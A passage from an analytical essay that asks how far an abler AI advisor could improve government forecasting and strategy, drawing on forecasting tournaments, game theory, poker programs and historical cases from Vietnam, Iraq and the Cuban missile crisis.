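Satopää and colleagues applied their model to the Good Judgment data and found that training, teamwork and the elite teams all worked mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to correct biases. According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, teamwork also brought in more information for short-range forecasts and reduced bias in long-range ones. In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by canceling noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate formulas also extract information.

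These results support the skeptic about analytic ability in one respect, because noise cannot fall below zero and a government can remove much of it cheaply. Slides from INSEAD (2023), the business school where Satopää works, list the usual methods, such as training and averaging many judgments. An advisor whose main strength was consistency would therefore predict much better than a single official, but only slightly better than a team whose judgments were averaged well.

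It is harder to tell whether a team can also run out of information to gain. The model measures information against omniscience, so it combines reducible uncertainty, such as a radio intercept that nobody translated, with irreducible uncertainty, such as a decision that a foreign minister will make next month. The tournament data do not show how much of the gap between a team's information and omniscience is reducible.

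### Five, ten and twenty-five years ahead

Tetlock also asked 13 experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997 a few much longer-range questions, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers. Both groups forecast which of about twenty countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also forecast which of forty borders would change or which states would break apart. The questions covered subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The Brier scores for these forecasts run from 0 to 1.

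| Subject and horizon | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

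The base-rate column is hard to beat because it uses the actual frequency, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat it in their ten-year and twenty-five-year forecasts. On average, they gave a 72% chance of going nuclear within 25 years to the countries that did so and a 9% chance to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes did no better than their colleagues from other fields.

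Barak and Edelman expect skilled forecasters and simple baselines to converge as the horizon grows. Forecasts about borders loosely fit this expectation, since the forecasters' lead over the base rate halved between 10 and 25 years. But on proliferation, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the specialists' edge grew with the horizon. At 25 years, proliferation specialists had a 97% chance of ranking a randomly chosen case where the event happened above one where it did not, compared with 89% for generalists. The follow-up attributes the high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

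The specialists' record rests on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only ones that went nuclear in the period. It also depends on how events happened to turn out. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

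They also point out that the specialists' success needed little computation. One could reproduce most of their answers by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it believes its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. On this view, expertise lies in knowing which questions to ask. An advisor that only calculates faster would then add little, but one that found such questions in fields where specialists have none, perhaps borders, would be valuable.

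### Professionals at work

Tournament players are volunteers whose forecasts have no consequences, whereas Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts that analysts wrote as part of their jobs. According to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the analysts were in two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs government leaders on the Middle East and Africa. Mandel gives edited examples of the forecasts in an article for Policy Options. One put the chance that either of two countries would start an offensive war within six months at 1 in 10, or "very unlikely".

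Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts. The analysts were good at separating what would happen from what would not, and their probabilities closely matched how often the events happened. Senior analysts separated the two better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions. Analysts choose what to forecast, so they might have kept to safe subjects. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this possibility on 2,013 forecasts and found no support for it, since the reports' key judgments were as good as their other forecasts. It also found that the analysts were underconfident. If events they called 75% likely happened 90% of the time, for example, they could have improved their scores by saying 90%, without learning anything new.

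In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey A. Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries, and found the opposite fault. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and claims they thought nearly certain were often false. Both findings can be true, since Friedman's officials answered questions someone else had chosen, while the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they followed for a living.

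Analysts also lose some information when they put probabilities into words. US analysts use a seven-step scale, from "remote" to "almost certainly". When Mellers and colleagues rounded tournament forecasts to seven steps and rescored them, ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy, but superforecasters' errors grew by 6% to 10%, depending on how the steps were drawn. In 1961 the US joint chiefs thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean better odds than that.

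### Wars and uprisings

Researchers also build statistical models to predict armed conflict. Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann warned in *Science* in 2017 against expecting too much of these models. Wars are rare, their causes interact, and the conditions that produced the last one may no longer hold. They argued that large datasets will not yield valid forecasts without a good theory to guide the model.

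Simple rules are also hard for these models to beat. VIEWS, a forecasting project based in Uppsala and Oslo, runs competitions to predict deaths from armed conflict, and it compares entries with rules such as assuming that the recent past will continue. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war, and in the next year two of those wars end and two new ones begin elsewhere. "Same as last year" gets 96 countries right. A model that also flags ten peaceful countries as dangerous, and catches one of the two new wars, gets only 88 right. Yet a foreign ministry would probably rather have the model, because the rule never warns of a new war. A score that counts every country equally can therefore undervalue the foresight that strategists want.

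### Reading the plateau

The best human forecasters are much better than ordinary ones but still far from perfect. Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasters' scores are close to the best possible, because the world is only partly predictable. The alternative is that the scores reflect only what people with jobs and families can do in their spare time.

A case from the first year of the tournament supports the skeptics. In September 2011 the organizers asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a constant forecast of 15% would earn, and untrained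 individuals did slightly better, at 1.31. Probably no amount of thought in September would have predicted the stabbing. The long-range study also supports the skeptics, because each forecaster added to the average improved it by less than the one before.

Much of the other evidence suggests that people could predict better than they do. When tournament forecasters gave a forecast of 100% early in the period when a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to a failure to update. A 45-minute course improved accuracy for most of a year. Both findings imply that ordinary forecasters had not reached the limit of accuracy, and superforecasters may be able to improve too. Mellers and colleagues write that nobody knows how close research is to the best possible forecast.

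The two readings imply different results for a much abler forecaster. If the world itself limits accuracy, such a forecaster would beat individuals, whose judgments are noisy, but would only match a well-averaged team of superforecasters given the same files. Several such forecasters would also give nearly the same probabilities, and only better intelligence collection would improve their forecasts. If human attention is the limit, the abler forecaster should also beat the team. Its lead should be widest where there is more relevant evidence than a team can read, and it should do no better than the team on the fisherman.

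It takes many questions to tell apart two forecasters whose estimates differ by ten percentage points. Suppose the correct probability is always 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while the other says 80%. The first forecaster's average lead on the Brier score is 0.01, but the standard deviation of the lead on a single question is about nine times that. The average lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions, and the first two years of the tournament had 199. A ten-point error could easily change a decision about a raid, yet it can go undetected in the scores for years.

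### Forecasts of what would follow from a choice

Nearly all these studies asked whether something would happen, but a leader choosing a strategy needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each option. Suppose she is deciding between a blockade and talks, and a forecaster who thinks she is equally likely to choose either puts the chance of war at 30%. War might be 50% likely after a blockade and 10% likely after talks, or the reverse. Both average to 30%, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of whether war will happen may not show her which option is less likely to lead to it.

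Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead a leader. Suppose that a blockade lowers the risk of war from 60% to 40% in severe crises and from 10% to 5% in mild ones, and that governments blockade in 40 of 50 severe crises but only 10 of 50 mild ones. War then follows 33% of blockades and 20% of the crises without one. A forecaster who had learned these frequencies would be right to expect war more often after a blockade, but a leader would be wrong to take this as a reason against blockades. She needs to know how a blockade changes the risk of war, which the frequencies alone don't show.

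The Good Judgment Project included a few conditional questions, but a prediction about what an option would lead to can be checked only if someone chose that option. This also makes it hard to learn to predict the results of choices, since a strategist who advises against a war never finds out how it would have gone. Tetlock and colleagues suggest training forecasters on simulations of battlefields or markets, where researchers can set the true probabilities and run the other branch. This would give fast and accurate feedback, though only about the simulated world. The human record provides a good deal of evidence about how well people foresee events, but very little about how well they foresee the results of their own choices.

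## Opponents who adapt, hide and bluff

A forecast about another government can prove wrong because someone acted on it. Suppose a defender's analysts correctly predict an attack through the northern pass. The defender moves its guns north, enemy scouts see them go, and the enemy attacks from the south instead. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, gives this feedback as one reason why political prediction will stay less accurate than weather forecasting. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, he writes, whereas governments adjust to one another's moves. Weather is hard to predict because it is chaotic, but opponents also make themselves hard to predict on purpose.

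### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player wins 1 from the second, and if they differ, he pays her 1. Suppose she tosses her coin and plays the side that comes up. He will then match her half the time whatever he does, so his average gain is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, even if he has studied her play for years. Choosing moves at random with set probabilities, as she does, is called a mixed strategy.

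Now suppose she plays heads 60% of the time. His best reply is to play heads every round, which wins him 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round on average. In general, if he plays heads with probability *p* and she does so with probability *q*, his average gain is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

When *q* is one half, the second bracket is zero and his choice of *p* does not affect his expected winnings. An abler player's possible gain therefore depends on how far the opponent strays from play that nobody can exploit. Exploiting her also makes him exploitable, because if she notices that he always plays heads and she switches to tails, he loses 1 a round, five times what he had been winning.

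People do stray from random play. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes a machine that the engineer D. W. Hagelbarger built from telephone relays in the 1950s to play this game against people. The machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, a gain of about 0.07 a round at stakes of 1. Luck would almost never produce so large a lead over so many rounds. A person can play heads exactly half the time and still be predictable. If she switches sides after 60% of rounds, a player who always bets on a switch gains an average of 0.2 a round.

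But finding such a pattern takes time. It takes about 100 rounds to tell a player who picks heads 60% of the time from one who picks it half the time, and few governments face the same opponent in the same situation that often.

### The best gamble is still a gamble

The political scientist Weisiger (2025) applies this reasoning to war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, where he considers what a country would gain militarily from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Writing of the "limits of genius", he argues that because war is so competitive, armies learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time and would suffer losses even when it won.

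Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would fall, and French and British forces moved into the Low Countries while the attack came through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and sent those forces south, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI advising Germany might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble.

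As with chaos, an advantage is possible without certainty, and even a modestly better gamble is worth a great deal when it could win France. If the Allied generals could have reversed the result by understanding the situation sooner, a better analyst in Paris might also have been worth more than several divisions, provided there were enough signs to read in time.

Weisiger adds that today's AI systems solve hard problems but fail at basic reasoning. He expects a military AGI, at least when armies first deploy it, to have blind spots that a motivated enemy would find. The enemy could then exploit them, as a player in matching pennies can exploit an opponent who favors heads.

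James Fearon, another political scientist, gives an example of an opponent whom no intelligence can predict. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a general privately tosses a coin to decide which way to attack. An AGI cannot anticipate the direction, at least until the general gives the order. Someone with enough detail about the toss might be able to predict it using physics, but the AGI does not have that detail.

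But a fair coin is the right defense only when the options are equally good. Suppose an attacker can take a northern route worth 2 to him or a southern route worth 1. The defender can guard only one, and he gets nothing if he takes the guarded route. If she tosses a coin, he always goes north and averages 1. Her best policy is to guard the north two-thirds of the time, which holds him to an average of 2/3 on either route. The coin toss, though perfectly random, gives him 50% more than that. To find the right odds, she must judge what each route is worth to her enemy, and that takes analysis.

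Suppose his advisor then discovers a third route, also worth 1, that neither side had thought of. Until the defender hears about it, he averages 1 instead of 2/3. Once she knows, her best strategy is to guard the north 60% of the time and the other two routes 20% each, which holds him to 0.8. By adapting, she takes back more than half of his gain from the discovery, but he keeps the rest.

It is unclear how often such routes exist. Weisiger thinks they are rare between well-prepared armies, because modern firepower destroys any force that masses and defenders can trade territory for time. An AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but the losses would still be heavy. He also points to Ukraine, where each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and netting. He thinks an AGI would be most likely to far outperform people in cyber operations, though *Deception and Detection*,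 an article in *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain than attackers from AI automation in cyber conflict.

### What a rival keeps to itself

An opponent can hide facts about the present as well as its next move. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight at all, since war is costly for both sides and they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each 20. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

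One of Fearon's explanations for why states fight anyway is private information, meaning what a government knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or misstate. (Another is that neither side may be able to trust the other to keep a bargain, which can happen even when nothing is hidden.) Suppose the second state's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30, and only its own leaders know which. War is worth 40 to it in the first case and 20 in the second. The first state can offer 40, which will satisfy its rival either way, and keep 60. Or it can offer 20 and keep 80 if the rival's costs are high, but if they are low the rival will fight, and the war is worth only 30 to the first state. The tougher offer has the higher average payoff whenever the first state thinks high costs are more than 60% likely. If it thinks they are 70% likely, it expects 65 from the tougher offer, so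 it can accept a 30% chance of war without either state making an error.

An advisor who could tell which kind of rival the first state faced would raise that state's average to 74 and remove the risk of war. But the advisor can't find out by asking. If the first state made better offers to rivals who claimed to have low costs, every rival would claim to have low costs. Evidence should change a belief only if its likelihood depends on whether the belief is true, and both kinds of rival would make the same claim. Anyone who was 70% sure of the rival's type before hearing the claim, even a superintelligence, should be 70% sure after it.

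In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed his own intentions because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war.

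A rival's actions can be better evidence of its intentions than its words if a bluffer would be reluctant to take the same actions. Fearon lists several, including mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that a leader would lose support at home for breaking. If determined governments mobilize in 80% of crises and bluffers in 20%, a leader who thought the two equally likely should be 80% sure after a mobilization that her rival is determined. But such a signal is often convincing because it creates a real risk of war.

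Even without a new signal, analysts can learn a good deal from the files they already have. Ten independent clues, such as a canceled holiday or an odd purchase of fuel, each 1.5 times as likely from a determined government as from a bluffing one, would together raise an even chance that the government is determined to 98%. A staff that noticed only three of them would reach 77%. An abler advisor should do best in cases like this, as long as the clues exist and the rival has not planted them.

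The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how far this might go. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved, and its spies had clearly identified Russian weaknesses. It could not have convinced the Russians of this without endangering its plan of attack. No advisor in St. Petersburg could have deduced that plan. But as Fearon notes, rational leaders should distrust their estimates when they know the other side has information they lack. He also mentions that Britain, Japan's recent ally, had a better idea of Japanese strength than the other European powers did. An advisor might at least have told the Tsar that he was overconfident and that he could find out why in London.

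Governments may also disagree about their chances because the world is complicated and some analysts handle complexity better than others. Fearon calls this "entirely plausible" but sets it aside, since he wants to explain war between fully rational states. An abler advisor would reduce disagreements that come from complexity but do much less about those that come from secrets. Fearon's theory shows that perfect reasoning would not end war, but not how many actual wars better reasoning would have prevented.

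### Missing data and surprise

The fullest case that AI will not end surprise is Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (International Security, Winter 2025/26). Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy now at MIT, argues that the data a state needs to avoid surprise are often unavailable. Some are hard to collect, as in North Korea, and others are corrupt, legally off limits or restricted by classification. Adversaries will use their own AI systems to plant false data. Even when the data are good, people may misunderstand them or distort them for political ends.

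Brenner's best example comes from 1962, when the United States did not fly its U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the dangers. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. He thinks a system trained only on historical data would be inclined to make the same mistake.

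He is right that no amount of reasoning could have produced the missing photographs, but the analysts could have drawn a better conclusion without them. Thirty-eight days without flights would yield no pictures of missiles whether or not any were there, so the lack of pictures should not have reassured anybody. Precedent was a reason to think missiles unlikely, but not to rule them out. A better advisor could have put the chance at, say, one in ten, and told the president that a single flight would be more useful than another month of analysis. The officials who were afraid of losing a plane might not have agreed.

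Brenner also draws on Handel's paradox, which holds that a very risky move becomes less risky because the defender thinks it unlikely and fails to prepare for it. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. Brenner says developers can train an AI system to account for the paradox but can't eliminate it.

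The logic of matching pennies partly answers the paradox. Suppose a surprise attacker gains 2 if the defender is unready and loses 4 if she is ready. He gains on average only if she is unready more than two-thirds of the time. A defender who dismisses the possibility of attack is never ready, so he gains by attacking. If she is ready on slightly more than a third of days, and he can't tell which, he loses on average by attacking. An abler advisor might well see this where a human staff had dismissed the scenario, but it still couldn't predict the day of an attack. If the policy worked, nobody would know whether it had been necessary.

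AI may also make the evidence worse. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, expects informants to use language models to invent plausible reports from the names, organization charts and past reporting they already have. He thinks this will make human sources whose reliability an agency has tested over time more valuable. He also gives an example of hiding that no surveillance system seems able to defeat. Scores of people in any city drop paper cups on the street every day, and occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a memory card for someone to pick up. If the spy drops the cup naturally, nothing about the act gives him away, though a security service can check every cup dropped by someone it already suspects.

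Brenner concedes that AI will improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting. This fits the rest of his argument, because a government can keep an intention secret more easily than it can hide preparations. Nobody can tell what Fearon's general will do until he gives his order, but after that his troops need fuel, ammunition and trains. If the preparations take ten days and a human staff would notice them on the eighth, an AI advisor that notices them on the fourth gives six days' warning instead of two. For a state that has to call up reserves, the extra four days could decide the war. Brenner grants that longer warning is valuable, but he expects warnings to remain uncertain.

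### Poker

The argument from mixed strategies assumes that serious opponents come close to unexploitable play. Poker is a good test of this because its players hide information and bluff. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to four professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the game in which players may bet any amount they have. In January 2017 Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four of the best specialists. Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, or nearly $15 a hand, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

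To limit the role of luck, the organizers had two humans play each deal at the same time with opposite cards, so that a good hand for one was a bad hand for the other (Kelly 2018, *Too Smart for Our Own Good?*). *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) gives the result's statistical significance as 99.98%. Every evening, the professionals also received a log of the hands Libratus had held that day, which should have helped them find its weaknesses. When they found one, Kelly reports, the program had usually patched it by the next day. One professional, Dong Kim, said he felt as if it could see his cards.

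Libratus won mainly by playing a strategy designed to be hard for anyone to exploit, not by learning its opponents' habits. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a game-theoretic method that first computes a blueprint for the whole game, then works out the details of the strategy as play reaches them. Unexploitable play earns exactly 0 on average in matching pennies, but many poker moves lose money against a well-mixed strategy, and the professionals made enough of them to fall far behind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) emphasizes the program's overbets (bets larger than the pot) and says that they upset long-standing human habits.

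Other programs also reached the top level. DeepStack did so with a neural network trained on randomly generated games, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat top players at a table of six. Professional poker players, who had practiced for years with money at stake and quick feedback, were therefore still well short of the best possible play. Foreign ministers get far less practice and much worse feedback, so it would be surprising if they were harder to exploit.

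It is less clear how much of this applies to states. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI depends on data and on many chances to train, while war is rare, unpredictable and fought with incomplete information. The point about data needs qualifying, since Carnegie Mellon University quotes Brown and Sandholm as saying that their techniques used no human data and were not specific to poker. But Libratus did need the complete rules. These let a computer play any number of hands and score each outcome exactly in chips, and nobody has such rules for a crisis over a strait.

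The hidden information in poker is also easier to reason about, because all the possibilities are known. A player who holds two cards knows that her opponent, before any other cards appear, has one of exactly 1,225 pairs, all equally likely. There is no such list for what a foreign government might be hiding. Brenner draws the same contrast with casinos, where the cards in the shoe limit the odds. In a crisis, as in the hostage raid, the most important possibility may be one that nobody has considered.

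A small advantage in poker shows only over many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that Claudico lost by more than 0.09 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game), a loss on the edge of statistical significance even after 80,000 hands. That implies that luck typically moves the result of a single hand by about 13 big blinds. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds a hand, roughly a ninetieth of that. If a leader's one great crisis were like one hand of poker, help from Libratus would hardly matter. Crises may well offer larger advantages, because leaving the Ardennes weakly defended is a much worse mistake than betting slightly the wrong amount, but nobody has been able to measure those advantages.

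Poker is also a zero-sum game. States in a crisis can both lose, as they usually do in a war, or both gain from a settlement that neither has thought of yet. An advisor could find such a settlement without outwitting anybody, but it would have a harder job persuading two governments, each with reasons to doubt the other, that the offer was better than fighting.

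## Good advice that domestic politics leaves unused

The third premise of the skeptical argument is that governments often have adequate analysis and act against it. An advisor may find a settlement that two hostile governments would both prefer to war, but it still has to persuade its own government to offer the settlement. A leader has to hold her cabinet together and win elections, and the option that is best for the state may prevent her from doing either. If this is a common reason why strategies fail, the files on failed policies should contain papers that predicted the failure, as the files on the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq do.

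### What ten percent would mean

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison estimated that analysts who have identified the option they prefer have normally done about 10% of the work of getting the government to act. For some problems, he thought, it might be as much as half. Much of the rest is bargaining among officials who run different departments and want different things. This bargaining often produces what outsiders take for a decision by "the government", and the departments can still change the chosen option when they carry it out.

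The 10% is Allison's own guess, and it is hard to see what anyone would count to check it.

Finding the best option can be a small share of the work and still have a large effect on the result. Suppose a policy takes ten weeks, one to find the best option and nine to win agreement and put it into effect. An advisor that finds the option overnight saves about a week, so the government can complete roughly 11% more policies in a year, a small gain, as the skeptic expects. But if the staff would have picked the wrong option in the first week, the government would have spent the other nine weeks on a mistake, and preventing that is worth far more than saving a week.

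### Cabinets without a ranking

The last two of the ten critiques that Betts collected concern politics. The ninth is that democratic government may not produce the clear and consistent goals that a strategy needs. This can happen even when everyone in the room is perfectly consistent. Suppose three ministers must choose between a raid, a blockade and talks:

| Minister | First choice | Second | Third |
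|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Raid | Talks | Blockade |
| Finance | Talks | Blockade | Raid |
| Foreign affairs | Blockade | Raid | Talks |

Two of the cabinet's three members prefer the raid to talks, two prefer talks to the blockade, and two prefer the blockade to the raid. Whatever the cabinet picks, a majority would rather have something else, and the result depends on which pair the chair puts to a vote first. Further study of the options can't reveal which one the cabinet prefers, because the group has no consistent preference.

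The tenth critique is that compromise, which makes domestic politics work, often ruins a strategy. Clausewitz observed that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch begins by jumping halfway. Betts's examples include Beirut and Bosnia. In 1982 the Reagan administration, whose State and Defense Departments disagreed about the mission, stationed a small force of marines in Beirut. They were too few to control the city and too closely tied to one side to pass as neutral. A truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, and the force left a few months later. In Bosnia in 1993, the UN secretary-general said that deterring attacks on the "safe areas" would take about 34,000 more troops. The Security Council authorized only 7,600, and two years later Bosnian Serb forces overran the safe area of Srebrenica and murdered some 8,000 men and boys.

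Betts accepts that both problems are real but denies that they make strategy pointless, because a government that fights without a strategy cannot explain how the killing will serve its ends. His earlier work on Vietnam also suggests specific replies. Presidents of both parties pursued the same aim there for more than twenty years, so a democracy can hold a goal steady. In *Misadventure Revisited*, Betts (1983) thought that a White House that remembered Vietnam might avoid half-measures if it again expected a slow and doubtful war, and either use decisive force or stay out. He added that nobody can know for sure in advance how large or long a successful operation must be.

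### Vietnam

*The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) argues that most of the leaders who took the United States into Vietnam knew it was a quagmire. The more familiar account is that they blundered in because they did not understand the country and believed reports of progress. If Gelb and Betts are right, better forecasts would have told the presidents little they did not already believe.

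President Johnson's advisers gave him gloomy advice about Vietnam in 1965. In a memorandum reprinted as *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, the defense secretary wrote that the chances of a favorable settlement under existing conditions were small and that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas, were winning. The first of his three options was to cut American losses and withdraw. Later that year he estimated privately that the war might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, and that even this would "not guarantee success". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recommended bombing North Vietnam in a memo of 7 February 1965, but in *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson* he stressed that the costs would be real and American casualties more visible.

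The presidents were mostly pessimistic too. Gelb and Betts find only a few short periods of real optimism, such as 1962 and late 1967, each followed by deep pessimism. Leaders chose a course likely to produce stalemate, hoping North Vietnam would tire first. In 1967 the American commander, William Westmoreland, told Johnson that the war would go on indecisively at current troop levels. He thought it could last three years with 95,000 more troops or two with 195,000 more, and Johnson authorized 55,000.

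Gelb and Betts argue that presidents persisted in Vietnam because each thought it vital not to lose the country to communism by force, given what a defeat would mean abroad and for him at home. Betts writes that Johnson feared an attack from the right for "selling out" Vietnam and one from the left for going too far. He also wanted to protect his domestic program, the Great Society, and worried that China might intervene. So he settled for a middle course, accepting limited criticism from both sides to avoid the full anger of either.

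A president can know the odds and still escalate. Suppose, for illustration, that fighting on has a 20% chance of bringing an acceptable settlement, which would do no harm. Leaving now would do the country 50 units of harm and losing later would do 100, so the expected harm of fighting on is 0.8 × 100 = 80, and leaving is better. Leaving now would also do the president 50 units of personal harm, but losing later would do him only 55, because the blame might fall on a successor. His expected harm from fighting on is 0.8 × 55 = 44, so he stays. If a better analyst lowers the estimated chance of a settlement from 20% to 12%, the country's case for leaving grows stronger, but the president still stays. He leaves only if he believes the chance is below about 9%.

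This is close to Betts's own judgment. He says disengagement would have had a chance in early 1965 only if Johnson and his two senior secretaries had known for sure that gradual pressure would fail and that the most pessimistic military estimates were right.

Betts gives some reasons to think that a far abler advisor might have come closer to supplying that certainty. Officials badly underestimated North Vietnam's determination and overestimated the room for a compromise. Johnson distrusted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and some of his civilian aides read the Chiefs' bleak estimates as a ploy to get a freer hand and an excuse in case of failure. An advisor with no career to protect might have been harder to dismiss. The staff also never seriously studied how to get out, as the political scientist Richard Neustadt later complained. Betts replies that a leak about such a study would have damaged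 the commitment. A system that worked up the option for the president alone would reduce that risk.

Johnson had a strong dissenter in George Ball, the under secretary of state, who recommended withdrawal in 1965, but it was hard to know in advance how far to trust him. When Johnson was considering whether to resume the bombing after a pause, Ball correctly argued in his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that bombing the North could not win the war. He also said that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China, which did not happen. A president who doubted the warning about China had some reason to doubt the rest of Ball's advice, even though in hindsight Ball looks like the advisor Johnson should have followed.

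Vietnam also fits the premise awkwardly because the leaders did not so much ignore analysis as use it to pursue an aim that later critics rejected. Gelb and Betts even say that "the system worked", since it prevented a communist victory until Congress cut aid to South Vietnam in 1974–75.

### Iraq

The government could have used the advice on Iraq without giving up the war. In January 2003, two months before the invasion, the National Intelligence Council completed two papers, one on the main challenges in Iraq after Saddam Hussein and one on the effects on the region. The Council coordinates the judgments of the American intelligence agencies. According to *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007), a summary of the Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry, the agencies judged that building a stable democracy would be a "long, difficult and probably turbulent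 challenge". The Washington Times (2007) reported that the papers went to scores of officials in the White House, the security agencies, the diplomatic service and Congress.

Warnings from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that Iraq would need a large American force for a long time had little effect. The committee later concluded that the administration had not taken them into account, according to The New Republic's *Intelligence Failure*. Senator Dianne Feinstein, quoted in The Nation, said that many of the predictions proved correct and that policymakers with access to them failed to act.

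Paul Pillar oversaw the agencies' assessments of the region. In *The Right Stuff* (2007), he points out that the agencies produced three coordinated assessments of Iraq before the war, and that hardly anyone remembers the two about the war's aftermath. A year earlier, in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that prewar intelligence was most remarkable for how small a part it played in the decision to go to war. He says no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Pillar was defending his profession, which was then taking most of the blame, but the distribution lists and the dates support his main point.

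The Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges* reports that President Bush said he had heard many warnings, "some of which happened, some of which didn't happen", and had weighed the risks against the rewards. He still believed that removing Saddam Hussein was worth it.

His reply has some force. The third assessment, on Iraq's weapons, came from the same agencies and was badly wrong, so a reader in January 2003 could not safely have trusted everything they said. A leader who receives twenty warnings, of which ten will come true, needs to know which ten. An advisor that separated them well, and showed what it would take to prevent each one, would have been more useful than another list of dangers. Timing also mattered, because by January troops were already on their way to the Gulf and cancelling the war would have been a public retreat. An advisor that finished the same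 papers the previous summer would have reached the president before he was firmly committed, but it is not clear that anyone would have read them more attentively.

### Six days in October 1962

Deliberation sometimes does change a leader's choice. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of the advisors he gathered that day expected to bomb the sites, and so did he. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

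The air force could not promise to destroy every missile in Cuba, so the Soviet Union might still be able to fire some after a strike. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor. The defense secretary, McNamara, had suggested a blockade as a course between attacking and doing nothing. A blockade also kept the other options open, since the president could still order a strike a week later but could not undo one. The advisors argued each option through in separate groups and criticized one another's drafts.

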